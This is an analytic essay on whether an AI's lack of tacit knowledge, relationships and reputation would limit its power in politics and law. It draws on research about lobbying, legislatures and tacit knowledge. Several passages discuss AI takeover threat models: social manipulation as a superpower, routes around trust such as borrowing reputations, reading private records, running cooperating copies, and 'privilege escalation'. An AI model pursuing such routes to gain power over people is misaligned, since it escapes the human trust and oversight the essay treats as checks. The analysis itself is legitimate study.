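# Tacit knowledge, relationships and reputation as limits on what AI could achieve in politics and law

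## The argument that influence rests on trust more than on intelligence

Besides good arguments, people who get laws changed or win cases usually rely on knowledge of how an institution works in practice, relationships with the people in it, and a reputation built on past dealings with them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that even an AI far better than any person at reasoning and language would not soon win political and legal contests, because such knowledge, relationships and reputations take years to build. Others reply that an AI could build them quickly, borrow them from people and organisations, or gain power without them.

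Two hypothetical lobbyists want the same amendment to a state bill on farm pollution, an exemption for small dairies. The newcomer is brilliant. She has read every statute on the subject, and her memo answers objections that nobody has raised yet. The veteran is a mediocre drafter with a shaky grasp of the chemistry, but he knows that the committee's chair settles the text with the other party's senior member a week before the public meeting. The newcomer submits her better amendment on the day of the meeting, when it is too late to change the text. The veteran also has the mobile number of the chair's chief of staff. When he tells her that the exemption would cover about four hundred farms, she doesn't check, because his figures have been reliable for fifteen years.

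In the sceptics' view, even a very capable AI would start out in the newcomer's position.

### Terms and claims

The veteran has institutional skill, the ability to get the decisions he wants from legislatures, agencies, courts and other bodies that run on rules and consent. This skill draws on his tacit knowledge, relationships and reputation. His feel for the chair's habits is tacit knowledge, which shows in practice but which he has not written down or cannot fully put into words. His relationship with the chief of staff, built over years of dealings, gives him access, the chance to be heard by someone with the power to decide. His reputation is what others expect of him based on his known past conduct and his track record, the past results they have observed.

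Two further terms concern the right to act. Formal standing is a legally recognised position, such as an office, a licence or the right to sign, that lets its holder act in an institution. Neither lobbyist has the standing to vote on the amendment. Legitimacy is the belief among people under an authority that it has the right to decide, so that they comply without being forced or persuaded each time. It attaches to the office more than to the person, so a governor whom everyone considers incompetent can still sign the bill into law.

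The sceptical argument combines three claims. The first is that political and legal success depends on tacit knowledge, relationships and reputation. The second is that even the most able actor can build these assets only slowly. The third is that an actor who lacks them cannot borrow them or succeed without them.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If success doesn't depend on these assets, the newcomer's draft wins on its merits. If it does, but a fast learner can build them quickly, she loses this session but wins the next, and an AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once might catch up even sooner. If the assets matter and take fifteen years to build, but she can rely on someone else's, she can succeed by hiring the veteran.

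The argument needs all three claims to be true, which makes it weaker than it sounds when told as a story about two lobbyists. Suppose a reader thinks the dependence claim is 80 percent likely, the time claim is 80 percent likely if dependence holds, and the no-substitute claim is 80 percent likely if both of the others hold. The chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. If each claim is only partly true, the AI would face a delay or need more effort, and how long the delay would last is an empirical question. Formal standing doesn't fit this scheme well, because a legislature could grant it to a machine in an afternoon or refuse it for a century, largely regardless of how long the machine could wait.

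### Authority, trust and the case against clever schemers

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stated the dependence claim plainly in a short essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. The essay grew out of a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. The definition had made intelligence mean the same thing as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are no longer the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he offers no figures.

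Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. On this view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the United States government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he adds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how the nation fares. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

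The presidency is a weaker example than Patel suggests, because it explains why whoever holds the office is powerful but not how a particular person came to hold it. Nomination and election contests may well reward some kind of intelligence, even if it differs from a physicist's.

Patel also accepts that Trump's skills and drives, whatever they are, "could be embodied in a digital mind". Developers are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts others' assumption that getting better at those tasks brings much power. He doesn't rule out training an AI on a politician's skills instead, and he doesn't defend the time claim or the no-substitute claim. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which suggests a way around the obstacle, since a firm can sign contracts, hire lobbyists and build a reputation.

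A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum also challenged the no-substitute claim. The reader argued that a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for a crowd usually belong to different people, so someone has to bring those people together, and whoever does so ends up with the power. An AI with suitable training might have both abilities, and might run as thousands of cooperating copies. On this view, an AI would need fewer human collaborators, but the objection does not dispute Patel's description of human politics.

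Four years earlier, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). Their main argument is that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead anyone plans, because events become so chaotic that simple rules of thumb do about as well as elaborate models. They therefore expect AI to be a far better engineer than chief executive. This argument is separate from the one about trust, and could hold even if nobody cared about reputation.

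Two passages bear on trust. In the first, they observe that societies and firms don't choose leaders for being at the very top in intellect, and that any talent for leadership may not carry over from one organization to another, as Steve Jobs's differing fortunes at Apple and NeXT suggest. In the second, they doubt that a sensible corporate board would blindly follow an AI chief executive if it could test the long-term strategy only by continuing to obey. People keep arguing even about whether human chief executives have done well. This is the dependence claim on a smaller scale, with the board in the chief of staff's role, but the board has no track record to go on.

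They are openly sceptical about social manipulation. They think intelligence brings diminishing returns in persuasion, and give the example of a person trying to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. The example is not strong, because adults mostly do get the toy back, by offering a swap or waiting, and people have bred and trained dogs for thousands of years to do what people want. It does show that reasoning is useless on a listener who cannot follow it, but legislators and judges can follow an argument, and part of their job is to respond to one.

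### What the Swedish enlistment scores show

Barak and Edelman use data from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every young man. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked those tests to records of who later ran for office. The scores cover men born between 1951 and 1980, most of whom took the tests at 18. Each man received a cognitive score from 1 to 9, based on a written test of problem solving and of numerical, verbal, spatial and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed those who scored 5 or more and scored their leadership on the same scale, based on social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

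The averages below are for 2011. The middle column converts the cognitive score into standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the population mean. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
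| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

Barak and Edelman report the cognitive figures correctly. The population mean is 5.1 and the standard deviation is 1.9, which puts members of parliament 0.7 standard deviations above the mean and doctors 1.2 above it. But the 2011 data slightly favor their case. Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data from the six elections between 1991 and 2010 give members of parliament an average of 6.7, about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Barak and Edelman also leave out the leadership column.

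They infer from the cognitive scores that intellect is not what makes a leader. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a country or a company, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, around three standard deviations above the mean, and plainly leaders do not. The army's scale cannot identify people in that range, because it gives its top mark of 9 to the best 4 percent. The scores still count against the idea that leaders come from the top 0.1 percent, because a parliament drawn from that group would average 9, and the Swedish parliament's average is far lower.

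Dal Bó and colleagues interpret the same data more favourably, as evidence that politicians are able. In the pooled figures, the average cognitive score rises with each level of office, from 5.6 for municipal council candidates who were not elected to 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Elected politicians also outscore their own brothers, and that gap is about 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background cannot be the main explanation. The two interpretations differ because Dal Bó and colleagues measure how far politicians are above the population mean, while Barak and Edelman measure how far they fall short of three standard deviations above it.

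A rough calculation shows how strong a link the scores imply. Sweden has 349 seats in parliament and about 7 million adults, or one seat for every 20,000 people. Imagine a scale of political success on which all adults form a bell curve and members of parliament are the top one in 20,000. Their average on that scale would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. In the simplest statistical model, a group's average lead on the test equals its average lead in success multiplied by the correlation between the two:

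0.84 ≈ correlation × 4.1

The correlation is about 0.2, where 1 would mean that test scores fully determined who becomes a politician and 0 that they had no bearing. The model is crude, partly because most adults never want a seat. Still, 0.2 is a fair summary of what these data can support, which is that cognitive ability helps but other factors account for most of the difference between politicians and other people.

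If that slope of 0.2 also applied to machines and the relationship stayed linear, an AI that was average in every other respect would need to score nearly twenty standard deviations above the human mean before its expected success reached the level of a seat in parliament. No human has scored anywhere near that, so the Swedish data do not justify extending the line that far or assuming that it curves upward.

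There are also reasons to distrust the comparison between occupations. Swedish universities admit students on their school grades, which reflect something close to what the army's written paper measures, so a high average among doctors reflects admissions as well as the demands of the work. Many able people also choose other careers over politics, and one reason physicists do not run the world is that few of them stand for office. Finally, when selection depends on several traits, people who succeed with less of one tend to have more of another, so comparing only the winners makes each trait look less useful than it was. Patel's remarks about Trump, Xi and Putin make this kind of comparison.

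Barak and Edelman anticipate the objection that there is more to intelligence than IQ. They agree, but hold that an AI's main advantage over people would be the rapid processing of large amounts of information, and that IQ is the nearest human measure of that. Their inference depends on this premise. If an AI could also surpass people at the things the psychologists assessed in the interview, the cognitive scores would be little guide to its prospects. The leadership scores don't prove the opposing view either. Doctors score about as high on leadership as members of parliament and half a standard deviation higher on cognition, yet doctors do not govern Sweden. Neither test captured what separates the two groups, which may be a taste for politics, or years in a party and the people one meets there.

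In the Swedish paper, 72 percent of the members of parliament elected in 2010 had earlier won a seat on a municipal council for the same party, which supports the sceptics more directly than any test score does. Most members had therefore served where colleagues could watch them. Parties may reward this service because it builds trust, because it teaches the work, or simply because candidates are expected to wait their turn. An AI would find some of these obstacles easier to get round than others.

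### The reply that social skill is intelligence too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended the opposite view since *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He and Nate Soares restate it in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not dispute that charismatic politicians get further than nerds. But by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, which includes charisma as well as calculus. They argue that charisma is as much a product of the brain as book learning is, so an artificial intelligence in their sense would be skilled at oratory as well as engineering.

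In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" a machine might develop, alongside strategy, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI itself. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular account loosely adapted from the book, argues that persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and that a mind far beyond ours might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiated with. It contrasts this with the common picture of an AI as a nerdy human who is brilliant with technology and hopeless with people. Alexander's example of what human skill can do is Hitler, who used oratory and a grasp of people's prejudices to take over a continent. But the example also shows the limits of skill, because Hitler had the gift early and still needed fourteen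 years to get from joining his party in 1919 to becoming chancellor in 1933, by appointment and with a mass organisation behind him.

Alexander also gives a reason to disregard evidence like the Swedish scores. He offers an illustrative scale of intelligence, based on evolution, that puts a rat at 30, a chimpanzee at 60, a dim human at 90, an average one at 98 and Einstein at 100. If minds are spaced like that, Dal Bó and colleagues were comparing people about a point apart, and the weak link they found doesn't show what a mind at 150 could do.

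Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), doubts that humans are so nearly identical. Her example is chess, where the Elo rating system converts differences in skill into odds of winning. By her figures, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion only in 1997, so crossing the human range took some forty years. The figures are loose, and some are guesses from an online forum, but they count against the view that humans occupy only a tiny part of the range of ability. They are less useful for judging how far ability can extend beyond the human range. In chess it extends a long way, and Barak and Edelman note that ordinary laptops now beat every human so thoroughly that competition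 is meaningless. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much better a persuader could be than the best human one.

Grace's more important point is that intelligence is only one source of power, alongside money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. She knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh a shortage of all the others. What a person can do in a modern society depends on whether others employ, listen to, pay or elect her, and people could refuse to do any of these things for an AI. Grace grants that AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating with one another, and she presents her conclusions as gaps in an argument rather than a refutation.

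The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares works well against the sceptics' point about skill but hardly addresses their point about reputation. Charm, judgement and timing are in the brain of whoever has them, so a good enough artificial brain could have them too. Tacit knowledge may be the same, but reputation consists of what other people believe. If the veteran lost his wits overnight, the chief of staff would go on accepting his figures until somebody noticed. An AI with perfect social skill would still have to change what the chief of staff believes, and it is unclear how long that would take or whether there are shortcuts.

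*Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this difference and takes a position between the two camps. A rich woman has what the post calls "keyholder" power because banks and companies respond to her passwords and signature. People with this kind of power have arranged or inherited a world in which they hold the keys. Such power is only partly transferable, and it tends to grow in proportion to how much of it a person already has, regardless of their intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to open locks without the key, as a hacker does. A large enough lead in intelligence might allow sudden jumps in power. But no individual seems to have made so drastic a jump since people first built systems of property and office, and the usual comparison with humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide because chimpanzees had no such systems for humans to get past.

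## Unwritten knowledge of how institutions work

A veteran lobbyist could tell a newcomer in one sentence when a committee chair settles the text of a bill, and she would then know to make her case before that. Other things he knows are harder to pass on, such as how to tell from a senator's voice that "I'll look at it" means no. How easily an AI could acquire knowledge like his depends on how much of it could be written down, even if nobody has done so yet.

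### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named such knowledge "tacit". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the fact that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Polanyi argues that she attends to the ride as a whole and notices the many small muscular movements she relies on only through their result. If she turned her full attention to the movements, she would wobble.

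Polanyi found the same structure in perception. People recognise a mood in a face but can describe only vaguely the signs they recognise it by. What medical students read about symptoms in textbooks is useless until they have practised diagnosing patients. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by her own effort. Researchers can sometimes identify the parts of a skill by studying it closely. Polanyi accepted that this helps with training, but he thought such analyses were never complete.

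In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying how this sort of knowledge spreads among scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Much of what insiders know about whose objection kills a bill is relational tacit knowledge. Suppose a committee chair drops any farm bill that a certain retired member dislikes. She keeps quiet about it because it would look bad, and her chief of staff never mentions it because he assumes everyone knows.

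Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. People also use it to judge the mood of a room. An experienced whip, the member who counts and gathers a party's votes, may sense from posture and silence that a meeting is turning against her before anyone objects.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by taking part in the group's life. Collins points out that a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent on the head with a baseball bat. That would not be a right move, and the group decides which moves are right. Similarly, a committee chair could win a vote by reviving an amendment she had promised to drop. The rules of procedure may well allow it, but her colleagues would still think she had cheated. They might forgive her if her party's leaders had forced her to do it or if the promise was an old one, but a new member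 can't look up which broken promises colleagues will forgive.

The three kinds usually occur together, and Collins says they feel the same to someone trying to learn them. He thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit but, "as far as we can foresee", not the collective kind.

Collins wrote that before large language models existed, and they complicate his claim. A standard example of collective tacit knowledge is the rules of a language, which nobody has fully written down. Language models follow those rules fluently without having made them explicit, so his claim still holds as he worded it. But an AI negotiating over a dairy exemption would only need to use its knowledge of what counts as fair, not state it. The models acquired a great deal of collective knowledge by processing vast amounts of a society's writing. Whether they could acquire a legislature's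 collective knowledge in the same way depends largely on how much of what happens there leaves traces they can learn from.

### Why written rules are not enough

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that every formal organisation depends on practical knowledge that its rules leave out. He called this knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning. In one of his examples, a ship's captain can cross an ocean using general principles of navigation, but near land he hands over to a harbour pilot who knows the port's currents and sandbars.

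Scott's best evidence that rules are not enough is the work-to-rule strike. Parisian taxi drivers protested by obeying the traffic code to the letter, and this brought the city's traffic to a halt because it normally relied on drivers knowing when to ignore the code.

A legislator can do the same thing. The United States Senate gets through its business largely because its members agree to skip steps that the rules provide for. In March 2021 Senator Ron Johnson refused to waive the reading aloud of a 628-page amendment, and the clerks read for nearly eleven hours. An AI could work out from the Senate's rules that any senator could do this, but it would need other knowledge to predict which senator would, on which bill, and how colleagues would punish that senator for it.

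Scott shows that institutions depend on somebody inside them having this knowledge. He gives less support to the claim that it takes a long time to acquire, because although a harbour pilot trains for years, thousands of ordinary taxi drivers know which traffic rules to bend.

### What legislatures lose when experienced members leave

If unwritten knowledge matters, a legislature that has to lose its experienced members should get worse at its work. In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long legislators could serve, and in 1996 the limits began to force members out even if voters wanted to keep them. California allowed six years in its lower house and eight in its upper house.

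*Adapting to Term Limits* (2004), by Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser, found that California's less experienced committees screened out fewer bills, and that legislators rewrote more of the committees' work at later stages. The legislature also changed the governor's budget less and oversaw state agencies less closely. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), by John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues, used a survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that term limits had shifted influence from party leaders and committee chairs towards governors and agencies. The limits had hardly changed what kinds of people won seats, so weaker recruits are unlikely to explain the shift.

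Lost knowledge is a more likely explanation, but when a term limit forces out a budget chair, the legislature loses her friendships and her reputation for keeping her word as well as her understanding of the budget. Even before she leaves, her colleagues know that she will soon be unable to return a favour or punish a broken promise.

A legislator who can't seek re-election has less reason to work. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2022), followed about 6,000 legislators in states with term limits. Once legislators could no longer seek re-election, they sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes, even though they were more experienced than ever. Some of the damage that people attribute to lost expertise is therefore probably due to lost motivation.

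Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman come closer to isolating knowledge in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014). They give each member a score for each two-year Congress, based on how far the bills she sponsors get:

score = (N ÷ 5) × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

N is the number of members in the chamber. Each s is the member's share of all the bills that reached one of five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, counts as 1, an ordinary substantive bill as 5 and a major one as 10. A member with an average share at every stage scores 1. Because fewer bills reach the later stages, each is a larger share of the total there, so a bill that becomes law adds far more to the score than one that is introduced but never advances.

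Scores rise with the number of terms served. Rank explains much of this, since long-serving members are more likely to become committee chairs, and chairs score far above other members. Majority-party members also score far above minority members. Senior members still score higher when Volden and Wiseman control for party status and position. But senior members who do not chair a committee also have more friends than newcomers, so this comparison does not separate knowledge from relationships.

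The effectiveness scores of members of Congress who came from state legislatures are more informative. Those who had served in highly professional legislatures, with long sessions and large staffs, tended to be more effective than other members. They arrived with no seniority and relatively few relationships in Washington, so their advantage probably came from knowing how to get a bill through. Professional legislatures may also attract more capable politicians, which would produce the same pattern. If the advantage is knowledge, it transfers to a new place better than a harbour pilot's does, and an AI that had learned the work in one legislature would not have to start again in the next.

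In its original form, the score credits members only for bills they sponsor, so a member who is very good at stopping other people's bills would look inactive.

Together, these studies support the dependence claim for experience as a whole, but they give much weaker support to the idea that most of the benefit comes from unwritten knowledge rather than from rank, relationships or motivation.

### A system that learned from the best support agents

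Some writers think AI has no access to tacit knowledge. *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, an undated Brookings commentary, argues that AI can use such knowledge only after experts put it into words. The commentary draws on 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work. Recorded features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30 percent of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that practitioners' unrecorded skill may explain some of the rest. Measurement error and missing variables may also contribute, as the commentary acknowledges, so the remaining 70 percent does not measure tacit knowledge.

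Direct evidence counts against the claim that experts must verbalise their knowledge first. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat for a large American software company. A typical chat took 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it working out what was wrong.

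The best customer service agents did things that are hard to specify. They asked more questions before offering a solution and knew how to calm an angry customer. A software supplier built an assistant on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past chats labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers, so the system could pick up their habits without anyone describing them. During a live chat, the assistant suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

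The company had only two trainers and a limited budget, so it introduced the assistant agent by agent, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's change in output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it. Agents who got the assistant had solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour before the rollout, and access to it added 0.30, or 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. On average the gain was mostly in speed, since the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

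Managers chose who got the assistant first, and could have favoured their stronger staff. But the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between agents, and a small pilot that gave the assistant to a random half or so of about 50 workers had results in the same direction. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. In this job, at least, the assistant learned part of what people learn from experience, and helped agents learn it in about a third of the usual time. That counts against a strong version of the time claim as it applies to knowledge.

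*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. AI assistance improved agents' interactions with customers, but not how often or how well agents resolved the underlying problem. The assistance also disrupted the work of the best performers. One possible reading is that a system can pick up an expert's manner more easily than her judgement. If so, a lobbyist with such an assistant might sound like a veteran without having a veteran's knowledge.

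### What a legislature leaves out of its records

The software company had almost ideal material. The chats in the study alone come to about two million hours of conversation, and many dealt with the same few kinds of problem. The transcripts contained everything the agents and customers wrote to each other, and the company soon knew whether the agent had solved the problem. Even so, the assistant offered no suggestions on topics where it had too little data.

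Politics supplies far fewer cases to learn from. Congress passes a few hundred laws in two years, and the fights over them vary much more than failed logins do. Thousands of other bills die, and they would be useful cases if the reasons were recorded. A farm bill may die because the committee chair disliked it, because the session ended, or because its sponsor traded it for something else. Outcomes are also harder to score, since a lobbyist who gets a weak bill passed may have spoiled the chance of a better one next year.

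The most valuable knowledge of how an institution works may leave no record at all. If a veteran knows that a certain senator will block any limit on manure storage, he probably learned it when somebody privately told him not to bother proposing one. Nobody drafted the bill, so the files contain neither the proposal nor the objection.

Political bargaining also involves an opponent, whereas a customer with a software fault wants the agent to succeed. A legislator bargaining over a vote has reason to hide how little she would settle for, and if she learns that a machine is predicting her behavior from past deals, she has reason to act differently in the next one.

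Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that experts form their judgements in talk that language models never encounter. Their main example is an earlier study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called the paper professionally done, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people seemed to be citing one another, and the paper belonged to a familiar type of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that years of mostly spoken exchange inside a closed group had taught the physicists what to ignore. A legislative aide does something similar when discarding an excellent memo from an unknown group.

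Several of the physicists' reasons, however, can be checked in a database, such as that an author has published little of note or that a journal's contributors mostly cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that it would be hard to say how much mutual citation is too much. That is a problem for someone writing a rule, but much less of one for a system trained on thousands of past judgements. The support assistant learned when to ask another question in this way.

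They also discuss a puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and that language models solved a year or so later. They think the models improved by drawing on what people had written about the failure or on corrections made by hand, rather than by reasoning better. Better reasoning would have produced the same improvement, so the episode does not settle the matter. If they are right, an AI would struggle to learn from its mistakes in politics, because aides who ignore a clumsy approach rarely publish their reasons.

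Still, the public record of legislatures contains far more than any veteran has read, including hearings, amendments, votes and campaign donations across fifty states and several decades. An AI that could search all of it might notice that a committee chair's farm bills fail whenever one dairy cooperative stays silent, and infer a relationship that nobody had told it about. This would be relational tacit knowledge gained without the social contact that Collins says a learner normally needs. This kind of knowledge matters most for predicting whose objection will kill a bill.

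Private records would be richer still. Collins and Thorne treat emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of conversation. Unlike conversation, these messages leave a record. A chief of staff who let an AI read fifteen years of her office's messages would give it a large part of what she knows about the chamber. Software that transcribes meetings could add more, although people who know they are being recorded may wait until after the meeting to say what is important. People seldom let strangers read their messages, so anyone who wants this knowledge needs a relationship with the people who hold the records, or help from someone who has one.

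### Whether using AI wears expertise away

Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that using AI erodes the expertise institutions already have. When one employee takes over from another, she learns how the work is done and adapts it to new circumstances. If an AI system takes over instead, the institution loses this "structured transfer of knowledge and know-how", and the person who used to do the work loses the practice that kept her skilled. They add that AI can only draw on the past, so an institution that depends on it gradually loses touch with a changing world.

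The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. They base the claim about loss of skill on early research, including a survey in which office workers reported on their own thinking. They base the claim about looking backwards on a critique of predictive systems, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending from old data. That critique applies less well to a language model that can read the latest committee papers, though such a model may still misjudge a custom that changed recently.

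Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the work he is answering seems to measure AI's effects against institutions as they ought to work. He makes the point in the abstract of his response, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* The choice of comparison matters for legislatures with term limits. A state that removes its lawmakers after six or eight years has already disrupted the way members teach their successors, and an AI assistant trained on a committee's old memos might give new members some of the knowledge they would otherwise never get.

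Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey's real contribution is to treat institutions as social processes that do more than produce outputs. His own reservation about their argument is that respect for institutional roles was collapsing well before AI arrived, and that AI is speeding up the collapse.

The support agents provide a partial test. They learned from the assistant. When technical faults cut it off, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. But the best agents also followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top workers make fewer original contributions, later versions of the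 system may have less to learn from when new problems appear.

If young legislative aides stop learning from older ones, an AI will have fewer veterans to outdo but also fewer to learn from. But aides who do more of their work through AI systems will also write down much of what their predecessors only said aloud.

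## Personal connections and access in lobbying

Knowing how a committee works doesn't get anyone a meeting with its chair. A newcomer who knew as much about a dairy bill as a veteran lobbyist would still need the chair's office to read her memo.

Far more people approach a congressional office than its staff have time to hear. The staff must choose whom to listen to before they know who has something useful to say, so they decide largely by who is asking. They favour people whose figures have held up before and whose bias they know, since they can allow for a known bias. A chief of staff may know that a veteran lobbyist works for dairies and won't volunteer the case against them, but also that he doesn't invent numbers. A newcomer's memo may be more accurate, but she would need an afternoon to check it.

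John Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in a January 2006 speech that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them. Some were honest and some weren't, he said, and without long-standing personal relationships there was "no way for us to tell the difference" (quoted in Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014, *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*). Boehner had close ties to many lobbyists, which gave him a reason to present such friendships as a safeguard, but a formal model leads to much the same conclusion.

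### The lobbyist as gatekeeper

A lobbyist's living may depend on being believed, yet clients with bad requests would pay him well to vouch for them. Hirsch, Kang and colleagues analyze this problem in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, assuming that politicians lack time more than expertise.

In their model, an interest group wants a favour from a politician, such as a lower tariff. The favour is worth a fixed amount π to the group. Its merit to the politician depends on facts she doesn't know, such as how many jobs in her district rely on the imported goods. Merit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum M, and she wants to grant the favour only if its merit is at least P. The average request falls short of P, so she refuses unless she learns more. Discovering the true merit takes her time, but the group and a lobbyist already know it. The group can approach her directly or pay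 the lobbyist to do it, and the contact itself costs the same either way.

Suppose that merit runs from 0 to 100 and the politician's threshold is 60. A lobbyist who cares only about money will bring her every request with a merit above

2P − M = 2 × 60 − 100 = 20

Requests between 20 and 100 have an average merit of exactly 60, so a visit from the lobbyist leaves the policymaker undecided. He would like her to think he is more selective. But if she trusted his word more than a group's own, groups with bad requests would pay extra for his help, and he would have no reason to turn them away. Because she can work this out, she gives his word no more weight than the group's, and he can charge only enough to cover his costs.

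Now suppose that the lobbyist also cares whether she decides well, perhaps because he used to work for her. He has a threshold of his own, L, and a number δ measures how much he cares about the decision compared with money. As long as the result is above 20, he takes a request only if its merit is at least

L − π/δ

If he shares her threshold of 60 and π/δ is 10, the fee tempts him to take requests that fall slightly short, but he refuses any below 50. The requests he brings have an average merit of 75, and she grants each one unless she happens to check it and finds it bad.

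She also has much less reason to check the other lobbyist's requests than the mercenary's. Half of the mercenary's requests are bad, and a bad one falls 20 points short on average, so checking a request saves her an expected 10 points. Only a fifth of the other lobbyist's requests are bad, and those fall 5 points short on average, so checking saves her an expected 1 point. This is roughly why the chief of staff took the veteran's word about the four hundred farms.

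The model has only one round, so neither lobbyist has a reputation to protect. The second lobbyist is credible because the politician knows what that lobbyist wants. If a dairy cooperative told an AI to win the exemption by any means, then however intelligent the AI was, the politician would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the mercenary. Better memos would not change that. The AI would have to be disposed to refuse bad requests, and the politician would need reason to believe that it was.

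Making claims easier to check would help a stranger more. In the model, a group with a good case but no trusted lobbyist gets its favour mainly when the politician investigates. If her staff could verify a farm count in minutes, perhaps with an AI of their own, she would investigate more often and the gatekeeper's word would matter less. This would work better for farm counts than for claims about how voters will react, which nobody can look up.

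Hirsch and colleagues tested the model on reports that lobbyists for foreign clients must file under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Unlike ordinary American lobbying reports, these list the politicians each lobbyist contacted. The data cover about 13,000 contacts with Congress between 2007 and 2010 on behalf of 88 foreign governments. Only about 2.3 percent of all possible pairs of lobbyist and politician had any contact. Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians whose politics resembled their own, but they brought those politicians fewer clients, as the model predicts. The pattern reversed for the pairs furthest apart politically, nearly all of which were from opposite parties.

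The evidence on fees is weaker. Each contact with Congress was associated with a fee about 0.4 percent higher, and contact with a like-minded politician was associated with roughly another 0.5 percent. That additional 0.5 percent was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the lobbying firm's size and other characteristics.

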